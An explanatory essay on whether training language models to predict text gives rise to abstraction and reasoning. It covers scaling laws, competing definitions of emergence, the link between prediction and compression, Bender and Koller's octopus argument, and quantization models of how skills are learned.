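# Emergent abilities in large language models: does learning to predict text produce abstraction and reasoning?

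## The claim, and what "emergence" and "abstraction" mean in it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of human writing, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that its predictions improve. Nobody programs grammar, arithmetic or facts about the world into it. Yet systems built on these networks translate, write software and prove theorems, and researchers disagree about where those abilities come from. Some think they come from the prediction task itself, because people write about a world, and beyond a certain point a network can predict their writing better only by capturing something of that world. Others think that prediction produces a very good imitation of the surface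 of language, and that abstraction and reasoning need something else.

### Learning to predict the next token

Training begins with random parameters. At every position in a passage the network spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and the training program checks which token the author actually wrote. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that true token. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a true token given probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, one given 0.25 costs 2 bits, and one given 0.001 costs about 10. The average penalty over $T$ tokens is the cross-entropy loss,

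$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to the loss, and the program shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss never reaches zero, because most sentences have several reasonable continuations and no predictor can know which one the writer chose.

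Suppose a training text reads "She put the key in the lock", and after "She put the key in the" the network puts most of its probability on "drawer". It is penalized for giving "lock" a low probability, and its next prediction is based on the text with "lock" in place. Engineers call this teacher forcing. During training, the model always predicts from the true earlier tokens, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. To generate text, a program instead picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In this process, called autoregressive sampling, a badly chosen token stays in the text and every later token depends on it.

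How low the loss goes depends on scale, meaning the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation spent. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as a power of each. For the model GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, uses the formula $L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$, where $C$ is computation in petaflop/s-days (a machine doing $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day) and the loss is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. One nat is about 1.44 bits. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which puts its loss at about 1.73. The exponent is small, so progress is steady but expensive: ten times the computation lowers the loss by about a tenth, and halving it would take nearly two million times as much. A later formula from researchers at DeepMind separates out the part that no amount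 of scale removes:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ counts parameters, $D$ counts training tokens, and $E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself.

These laws predict a larger model's average loss over all text, but not which sums or arguments it will get right. Scores on particular tasks change less smoothly than the loss, according to an explainer on emergence from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

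### Base models and post-trained models

Training on next-token prediction alone produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because many internet documents that contain one question contain a list of them. The assistants people use have also gone through post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the training program rewards the better ones, sometimes using an automatic check that the answer is correct.

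In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, distinguished sharply between the stages of training in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, which Thompson (2023) transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. He said that the network learns about the world during pretraining, and that the second stage adds no new knowledge and only communicates how the network should behave. The distinction has since become less clear. In November 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever relayed reports that laboratories now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

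The dispute depends on this distinction. GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model, so whatever it could do was evidence of what learning to predict text can produce. When a 2026 model solves a hard problem, prediction is only one stage of the training behind that success, and the way people use the model may also contribute. CSET notes that asking a model to think step by step can improve its mathematics a good deal with no further training.

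### The claim in its strongest form

In its strongest form, the claim its defenders make is that text is produced by people who reason, remember, want things and live among physical objects, so a network that predicts text well enough must represent those causes, since nothing else accounts for what comes next. On this view, training to lower the loss is enough to produce the representations, and no one has to design them or add a separate faculty of reasoning. More scale lowers the loss further and so brings more abstraction, with some abilities appearing abruptly.

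Sutskever gave the best-known version of the claim in a 2023 interview with Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". In the conversation that Thompson transcribed, he illustrates it with a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, so the next word is a name. A reader who has absorbed only the style of detective stories could list the characters, but would need to understand the clues to put high probability on the right one. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a transcript in which a physics student questions a professor, who thinks in silence and then replies. The transcript leaves out the thinking, but the network still has to predict the reply. Sutskever also argued that a predictor of human text need not stop at human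 level, because a good enough one may be able to extrapolate what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person has existed.

Branwen's essay gives rough numbers for the idea. They are in bits per character, so they can't be compared directly with losses per token, and they are illustrations more than measurements. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each. Knowing letter frequencies reduces that to about 5, spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4, and which words tend to occur together to a little under 3. Around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines. People reach about 0.7 on the same task, and Branwen's argument concerns what a model must learn to close the remaining gap. If a sentence says Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, any reader notices the pronoun, yet a model that always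 gets such pronouns right gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Vocabulary and grammar account for most of the early improvement, and by the end nearly all the remaining gains come from learning about causality, common sense and other people's motives. If so, a tiny fall in loss late in training can reflect a large gain in ability.

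Branwen writes in the essay that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. In bits, GPT-3's loss is about 2.5, roughly a quarter lower than GPT-2's. This makes GPT-3's gain in ability more striking relative to the drop in loss, but it also weakens any forecast that cutting the loss by another 30% will bring an equal gain.

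Branwen distinguishes this strong scaling hypothesis, on which a simple architecture needs only size and data, from a weak one, on which researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece and scale each of them. Sutskever has since moved away from the strong hypothesis. In the 2025 interview, he told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. In a follow-up reported by The Decoder (2025), he added that scaling would keep delivering improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. His new position leaves open how much abstraction models have already gained from learning to predict text.

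### What the sceptics deny

The best-known critics do not all reject the same part of the claim.

- Emily Bender, a linguist, denies that a system trained on the form of language acquires its meaning. Bender and three co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a model that strings words together by their statistics.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic since the days of GPT-2, denies that language models have any form of intelligence.
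- Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award and founded AMI Labs to build a different kind of system, denies that language models reliably understand physical laws or can predict what actions will lead to, as Nam (2026) reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*.
- François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, denies that solving problems is enough to show intelligence. The text of ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* adds the condition that a system should solve them efficiently, and its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, drops AI agents into unfamiliar interactive environments to see whether they adapt.

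According to Park Ji-eun (2026), in a Korean-language report for iNews24, LeCun said in October 2026 that current AI replays knowledge people have accumulated, but he now makes an exception for mathematics and software development. Those are the fields where a computer can most easily check an answer and reward it. There is also new evidence bearing on Chollet's position. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and later models have scored higher. This result counts against the idea that systems built on language models cannot adapt to novelty. It is much weaker evidence about what next-token prediction does by itself, because GPT-6 Astra is a post-trained model and the test set-up let it carry notes forward as it worked.

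### What "emergent" can mean

People who argue over whether language models have emergent abilities often have different things in mind.

"Emergence" most often means that an ability appears suddenly as models are scaled up. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), defined emergent abilities as those "not present in smaller-scale models" but present in large ones, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not predict them. The usual example is three-digit addition. CSET notes that an ability can be absent in small models and present in large ones without having appeared suddenly, just as professional basketball players gradually gain abilities they lacked at age five. An ability is emergent in this sense only if it appears abruptly and unpredictably. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell,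 2025), a survey of about 100 papers found that most use the word this way.

Other researchers call an ability emergent when nobody trained the model for it. Branwen's main example is that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although it was trained only to predict the next word. Studies of analogy and legal reasoning in language models have used the word in the same way. This definition is too broad. As CSET says, developers design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm, so every ability a network has is emergent in that sense. It is also hard to show that nobody trained a model for an ability when the training text is full of worked sums and legal argument. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more of the world that language already contains, the less surprising it is that a network trained on language has such abilities, and that the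 training may in effect have programmed them in.

Krakauer and colleagues base their own proposal on the study of complex systems, where emergence means that a system can be described in a new and much shorter way that still predicts what it does. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts the behaviour of water from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of each molecule. The counterpart for a language model would be a small set of internal variables that explain and predict its behaviour on some task without reference to the individual weights. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: a new internal organisation that comes with scale; a rapid change of organisation, like a phase transition; compressed representations that the system itself uses; a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities; and generalisation, in which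 what the system learned on one task helps it with another.

On this view, a jump in scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Fluids show emergence without one, and a half-written computer program that does nothing until someone adds its last control loop will show a large jump without any emergence. The authors apply a stricter standard to things that learn than to things like water, because training adjusts every component of a network individually to fit an already complex environment. They call this "knowledge-in" emergence, as opposed to the "knowledge-out" kind, in which simple, identical parts generate structure by themselves. Since a network is trained to behave well, its good behaviour is not enough to show emergence, and one has to examine how it works internally. In September 2025 they judged the evidence on language models provocative but incomplete.

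The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks this sort of network shows genuine emergence, of the kind found in physics, chemistry and biology. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but no one can derive the whole network's abilities from it. For instance, no single neuron or layer can recognise a cat by itself. Havlík also stresses that the system is sensitive to tiny changes. In one experiment, changing a single starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ had as much effect as redrawing all the starting weights at random.

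The disagreement is over whether emergence requires only that the whole be hard to derive from the parts, or also that a shorter description of the whole exist. The second requirement matters more for the question of abstraction, because the behaviour of a network that had memorised a billion separate cases could be as hard to derive from its neurons, and as sensitive to its starting weights, as that of a network that had learned the rule behind them.

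### How to recognise abstraction

An abstraction here is a rule or representation that covers superficially different cases and can be applied to new ones. Column addition is an abstraction because the same carrying procedure works for 27 + 35 and for a pair of fifteen-digit numbers, but a lookup table of sums is not, however long. The rule and the table give identical answers on familiar problems, so a benchmark score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

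One test is success on new cases. For example, a researcher could remove every sum of ten digits or more from the training text, then ask the model for sums of fifteen digits. A model that had learned a procedure for addition could still answer, but one that relied on a table of memorized sums could not. In practice, it is hard to know which cases are new. Krakauer and colleagues point out that the training data of language models are typically unknown, so a high score may depend on the model having seen very similar questions in training. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model on data they have built themselves, but such a model is much simpler than a commercial system.

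Another test is whether a model stays accurate when a problem keeps its structure but has different surface details, such as the names in a word problem, the order of the facts or the symbols. A model that has the rule should do about as well as before, whereas one that relies on a shortcut, some superficial feature that happened to go with the right answers in training, will lose accuracy. Some loss proves little, since people also slow down and make mistakes when they meet unfamiliar notation. The size of the drop matters more, ideally compared with the drop that people show on the same changes.

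The third test is causal use inside the network. Researchers look for a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent the abstraction, alter it, and see how the output changes. In an addition problem, they might look for the carry. If switching it from 0 to 1 raises the next column's digit by one, the network was using it to compute the answer. Finding the pattern is not enough, because a network can contain information that has no effect on what it does. This test can also expose a large collection of narrow rules, which the behavioural tests miss because the rules together cover most new and disguised cases. Krakauer and colleagues raise that possibility for a well-known network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Some researchers found a compact model of the board inside it, and others concluded that it was closer to a "bag of heuristics".

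A network could pass all of these tests after using far more text and computation than any person would need. It would then have abstractions, but not intelligence as Chollet or Krakauer and colleagues define it, because their definitions include efficiency.

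## Theoretical arguments that better prediction requires abstraction

Sutskever's detective novel example makes it plausible that good prediction needs understanding, but it is a single example. The more general arguments come from information theory, in which predicting a text well and compressing it well are the same task. The best compression uses the rules behind the text, so a good enough predictor should contain those rules too. Each step of this argument needs some care.

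### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. The sender can use arithmetic coding, which divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. The sender keeps the part belonging to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. If the true tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the final interval is 0.0625 wide, and sending a number inside it takes about 4 bits. The receiver makes the same divisions and identifies each token by which part contains the number.

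In arithmetic coding, the width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens, and the length of the message is within a bit or two of the negative logarithm of that width. That logarithm equals the average pretraining loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) concludes that training a language model already trains it to compress as much as possible. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can have an average length below the entropy of its source, which limits how far this compression can go.

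Delétang and colleagues also tested this with Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. More surprisingly, it compressed patches of photographs to 48.0% and recorded speech to 21.0%, beating PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%), formats designed for images and sound. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the model, 43.4% and 16.4%.) The model's parameters stayed fixed, so it was adapting to pixels and sound waves using only the data in its context, at most 2,048 bytes at a time.

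Why should compression favour rules? Take a file of the sums of every pair of three-digit numbers. It has 810,000 entries, and since each sum lies between 200 and 1,998 it needs about 11 bits, so the answers fill about a megabyte. A program for column addition fits in a few hundred bytes and produces the same file. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program that outputs a string $X$ its Kolmogorov complexity, $K(X)$. Any predictive model $M$ gives an upper limit on it, which Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, write as

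$$K(X) \le K(M) + L_M(X) + O(1),$$

where $K(M)$ is the length of a description of the model, $L_M(X)$ is the length of the text when encoded with it, and $O(1)$ is a constant. To make the total small, a regularity that recurs throughout the text should go into the model once.

However, the pretraining loss measures only $L_M(X)$, not the size of the model's parameters. If the parameters are included at two bytes each, Chinchilla's "compressed" gigabyte is about 140 times the size of the original. A network that large could store a great many lookup tables, so a low loss doesn't show that it predicts without them.

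Sending the training program instead of the parameters repairs the argument. The sender and receiver start from the same random network, use it to encode or decode each batch of text, and then train it on that batch. The length of the message is then the length of a short program plus the sum of the losses over training. Because each batch is new when the network predicts it, memorised text helps only when it recurs, while a rule helps with every case it covers. In this version, the evidence for abstraction is both how fast the loss on new text falls and how low it ends up.

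### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that takes the preference for short descriptions to its limit. It considers every program $q$ that could predict a sequence and gives each a starting weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so that every additional bit halves the weight. Programs that predict the text well gain weight as it comes in, and the predictor averages their forecasts. The probability it gives to a text $x$ is

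$$S(x) = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)} q(x).$$

Since the sum includes every program, it is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q).$$

Suppose a 10,000-bit program describes the process that produces the text. Solomonoff's predictor is not given the kind of rule to look for, but it loses at most 10,000 bits more than a predictor that uses the true process from the start, no matter how long the text is. Over a million tokens, that is at most 0.01 bits per token on average.

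A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, does not meet the assumptions of this proof. Solomonoff's sum runs over all programs, and no computer can evaluate it because no general method can tell whether a program will eventually produce the text or run forever. A transformer can represent only what its parameters and fixed number of layers allow. The weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ favour short programs by definition, whereas any bias a transformer has toward simple rules must come from its architecture and training algorithm. Training also makes small adjustments on a finite sample, so it may produce a worse predictor than Solomonoff's, which weighs the evidence exactly.

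Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, concludes that there is "no general mathematical equivalence" between transformers and Solomonoff induction, but whether one approximates the other is still open. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, explore the hypothesis that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs, and their results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data. They chose this data to push the networks towards Solomonoff's predictor, so the results may not extend to networks trained on human text.

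Limited computation could make abstraction more useful for prediction. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Some patterns, such as "gliders", move across the grid as units. A predictor with unlimited computation could apply the rule cell by cell and would not need the concept of a glider. A predictor that can't run the rule for long enough would do better by learning which objects exist and how they move, even though the program that generated the data contains no description of them.

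Their experiments also show why a short generating rule isn't enough. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, under three similarly simple rules, so all three datasets have very short descriptions. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the loss fell quickly and levelled off. Under rule 54, it kept falling as the computation increased. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, because the outcome looks random to anything that cannot do the full calculation.

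### Hidden causes

The strong claim is that a predictor must track the hidden causes of a text. As an example of how it could, suppose it reads diaries from two towns, one wet and one dry, with half the diaries from each. Each entry is just "rain" or "dry", and no diary names its town. It rains on 80% of days in the wet town and 20% in the dry one. Applying Bayes' rule to the entries so far gives the probability $b$ that a diary comes from the wet town, and the best forecast of rain for the next entry is $0.8b + 0.2(1-b)$.

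| Entries so far | Probability of the wet town | Probability that "rain" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| rain | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| rain, rain | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| rain, rain, dry | 0.80 | 0.68 |

A predictor that ignores earlier entries loses 1 bit per day, and one that is given the name of the town loses 0.72 on average. By the same reasoning as in Solomonoff's bound, the predictor in the table loses at most 1 bit more than the second over an entire diary. It must have inferred $b$ in some form, since anyone can recover $b$ from its forecasts. It could still be using a lookup table, with a separate forecast for each of the million or so possible diaries of twenty days. But the forecast depends only on the number of wet days minus the number of dry ones, which can take 21 values after twenty days. A predictor can therefore make the same forecasts with far less memory by keeping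 that count, which stands for the hidden cause.

Learning about a hidden cause reduces a predictor's loss only to the extent that the cause changes what people write. In an example of Chedid's, one of two explanations has a probability of 0.95, and the likely explanation gives the next token a probability of 0.70 while the other gives it 0.69. The combined forecast is 0.6995, so a predictor that confused the two would have almost the same loss. If instead the likely explanation rules a token out and the unlikely one gives it 0.8, the token's probability should be 0.04, and a predictor that dropped the unlikely explanation would incur a large loss whenever the token appeared.

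Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used hidden causes to explain how a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although few documents look like that. In their theory every training document has a hidden concept $\theta$, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, and an ideal predictor averages over the concepts that fit the prompt:

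$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\, p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta.$$

Each example multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by a factor that is on average less than 1. After enough examples, only the right concept matters. The joins between examples provide misleading evidence, because a real biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the proof requires the evidence within each example to outweigh it. The proof also assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly and that the concept was in the training data.

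To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Networks trained on only one concept, or on text with random transitions, did not learn from examples at all, which supports the idea that inferring hidden concepts during training produces the ability. But the networks also failed on prompts from concepts absent from their training text, so they had learned to choose among familiar rules but not to work out new ones.

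Later evidence on the Bayesian account is mixed, and shows that real models are at best approximately Bayesian. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, cites work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function absent from their training. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites experiments in which language models broke a rule that Bayesian learners must obey. The rule is that when the order of the data doesn't matter, forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction as more data arrive.

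### What the chain rule guarantees

People sometimes object that a system trained one token at a time can't capture anything that needs planning, such as a proof or a plot. The standard defence is the chain rule of probability:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

This holds for any distribution over texts, including texts whose authors planned every sentence in advance. If the conditional probabilities are exactly right, sampling one token at a time reproduces the whole distribution. So the objection is wrong as a claim about what next-token predictors can express.

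The chain rule guarantees only that the right predictor exists. Training may not find it, as experiments on planning tasks have shown, and a network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to compute it. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a text that contains two prime numbers and their product. The chain rule applies whichever comes first, but predicting the product from the primes takes one multiplication, while predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. No known method can practically factor large numbers of this kind on ordinary computers.

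They found such a gap in trained networks, using eight steps of rule 30. A transformer predicting the final state from the initial one reached the lowest possible loss. When predicting the initial state from the final one, it stayed above the lowest possible loss at every problem size they tried except the smallest. Models trained on records of chess games had a higher loss when the final position came before the moves than when it came after. Yet they learned more structure from the harder order, by the researchers' estimate, which is based on the area between the loss curve and its final level. A lower loss on one arrangement of the data therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned more.

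### What the average loss leaves out

Few tokens depend on reasoning, so learning to reason may barely change the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a reasoning step, and a model without the relevant skill gives the right token a probability of 0.25 while a model with it gives 0.9. The skill lowers the loss by 1.85 bits on each such token, or 0.000185 bits per token on average, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of GPT-3's loss. If another model predicts style slightly better, lowering the loss by 0.02 bits on half of all tokens, its average loss falls by 0.01 bits, over fifty times as much, even though its reasoning has not improved.

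Under the compression argument, the same figures favor learning the reasoning skill. Over ten trillion tokens of training text, it saves about 1.85 billion bits, or 230 megabytes. A program for most kinds of reasoning would be far smaller than that, so a perfect compressor would include the skill. It is less clear whether training by small steps will find a skill that contributes so little to each step. Models of sudden skill learning are attempts to predict when it will.

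Pan and colleagues found this kind of ordering for facts. In their theory, a model of limited size captures grammar first, then common facts, then rarer ones. They trained models of different sizes on invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Small models learned only the people who appeared most often, and learning the rest required larger models. They did not test reasoning, and a small model might learn a rule of inference even when it misses rare facts, because the rule applies to many different texts.

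Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, showed how badly a predictor with low average loss can fail on rare text. Suppose an ideal predictor of binary sequences is changed so that, after an opening that occurs in one document in a million, its next 10,000 predictions are coin tosses. Its average loss per document rises by at most 0.01 bits, but in any document with that opening, those 10,000 predictions are useless. In general, if a predictor's average loss is within $\eta$ bits of the ideal, its extra error is of order $\eta$ averaged over all sources of text, but can be of order $\eta/w$ on a source that makes up a fraction $w$ of the data. Li and Teng proved that no better guarantee is possible. Raising a rare task's share of the training data improves the bound, which is a reason for developers to add worked reasoning deliberately instead of expecting it to emerge as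 loss falls.

Models with the same loss can also differ in what they have learned. Xie and colleagues trained transformers with 12 and 16 layers that both reached a loss of 1.33 on held-out text, but scored 81.2% and 84.7% at learning from examples. This is weak evidence because the margins of error overlap. Their LSTM, an older type of network, is stronger evidence because it scored 95.8% despite a slightly worse loss of 1.35.

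Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models on artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Most of the models filled in missing words, as Google's BERT does, instead of predicting the next one. Once the loss had stopped improving, further training still made the models better at other tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and the researchers could also train a model to reach the same loss while being worse at other tasks. The better models had parameters in "flatter" regions, where small changes barely affect the loss, and the researchers proved that the usual training algorithm moves towards such regions. So some of what makes a network's knowledge reusable comes from how the algorithm searches, and the loss doesn't measure it. This supports the strong claim in practice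 but undermines the idea that lower loss itself makes the knowledge reusable.

### The octopus argument

The arguments so far assume that a text contains enough evidence of its causes for a predictor to recover them. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, deny this for meaning. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets, because it has no access to what speakers intend to communicate.

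Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. When a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are and cannot help. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

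Besides making a claim about the word "meaning", Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They reason that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. The compression argument challenges this step. Memorising is an inefficient way to predict B's replies, and if they follow from facts about ropes, levers and bears, a model of how those things behave is a shorter description of the replies than a list. The telegraph messages between two islanders may not contain enough evidence to build that model, but this is less of a problem for a training corpus that includes physics textbooks and accounts of bear attacks.

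Bender and Koller also argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what the programs do when they run, could not learn to execute a program. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems too strong, because the expected result in a test is also text, and a next-token predictor is penalised for predicting it wrongly even if it was not designed to recognise tests. Text that records both an expression and its result therefore contains part of the relation between form and meaning that Bender and Koller say is missing.

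Bender and Koller's case is stronger for words about physical things. The octopus could learn from text that coconuts are hard and round and grow on palms, but it still couldn't pick one out from a row of objects it had never seen. If two possible worlds would produce exactly the same texts, a model's loss would be the same in both. Bender and Koller allow that a system with pictures, or with signs of whether its listeners understood, might learn some meaning. Many current models have trained on both images and human feedback, so their ability to give sensible advice about bears does not refute the argument. Success by a model trained only on text would not necessarily settle it either. They write that if a system trained without paired translations came to translate as well as one trained with them, one might conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

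Abstraction, as defined here, requires less than meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. A network could learn a rule for adding numbers, or for what follows from a set of premises, and apply it to new cases without being able to connect any word to an object. Bender and Koller accept that language models learn a good deal of grammar and some similarities between words. Even if they are right that a model trained only on text can't connect words to the world, it could still learn the kind of general rules that the compression argument predicts.

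## Mathematical models of why skills appear suddenly

The compression argument does not predict when a network will learn a rarely needed skill during training, or whether it will learn the skill gradually or suddenly. Researchers have proposed several mathematical models to answer these questions.

### How a smooth average can hide jumps

Suppose a network has to learn 1,000 equally common skills, and it learns each one all at once, at a random moment in training. Each new skill lowers the average loss by a thousandth of the total, so a graph of the average looks like a smooth slope. Someone testing a single skill would see complete failure and then complete success. But 1,000 skills that each improved gradually could produce the same slope, so you can't determine from the average loss whether the skills were learned suddenly or gradually.

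*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, defines an ability by a series of networks, a set of questions and a scoring rule. The average score is $A_s(\lambda)$, where $s$ is the scale of the network and $\lambda$ is some condition of the task. The ability is a candidate for emergence if every network's curve is smooth in $\lambda$, but the curves approach a limit as $s$ grows that changes sharply at some critical value of $\lambda$. Zhao reserves "mechanistic emergence" for cases where the ability is produced by an internal mechanism different in kind from the one in small networks. The stricter term is needed because a pass-or-fail score can make steady progress look like a jump.

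### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from three hypotheses. Knowledge comes in discrete skills, or "quanta", which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most useful skills first. And the frequencies with which predictions call on the skills follow a power law, so that the $k$-th most common skill has frequency

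$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is positive and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1.

Assume that each prediction depends on one skill, and costs $b$ bits before the network learns that skill and $a$ bits afterwards. Once it has the first $n$ skills, only predictions that need a later one still cost $b$. Replacing the sum over those later skills with an integral gives

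$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

So the removable part of the loss falls as a power of the number of skills, although each skill arrives at once. With $\alpha = 0.4$, $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, the figures are:

| Skills learned | Average loss (bits) | Fall in average loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.314 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.127 | 0.0005 |
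| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.00002 |

Learning the 101st skill lowers the average loss by less than half a percent, but it lowers the loss from one bit to zero on the one prediction in 2,000 that needs the skill.

This becomes a scaling law if we assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills a network can hold is then proportional to its number of parameters $N$, and its removable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If data is the limit instead, and a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, where $D$ is the amount of data. In the example, the 1,000th skill is 25 times rarer than the 100th, so learning ten times as many skills takes 25 times as much data.

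### Sparse parity and real text

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on a task called sparse parity, in which a network receives a string of bits and must classify the number of 1s in a few hidden positions as odd or even. If there are three positions, finding only two doesn't help, because the third changes the answer half the time. The skill is therefore close to all-or-nothing by design. The researchers trained small networks on a mix of 500 such tasks, with frequencies following the power law for $\alpha = 0.4$.

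The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Learning time should have been inversely proportional to a task's frequency $p$, but it scaled as $p^{-0.81}$, and the average loss fell with training steps with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. The experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a scaling law when the data has the right structure, but it doesn't show whether ordinary text has that structure.

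For text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest this is because most tokens depend on many skills. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small drops can add up to any smooth decline. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

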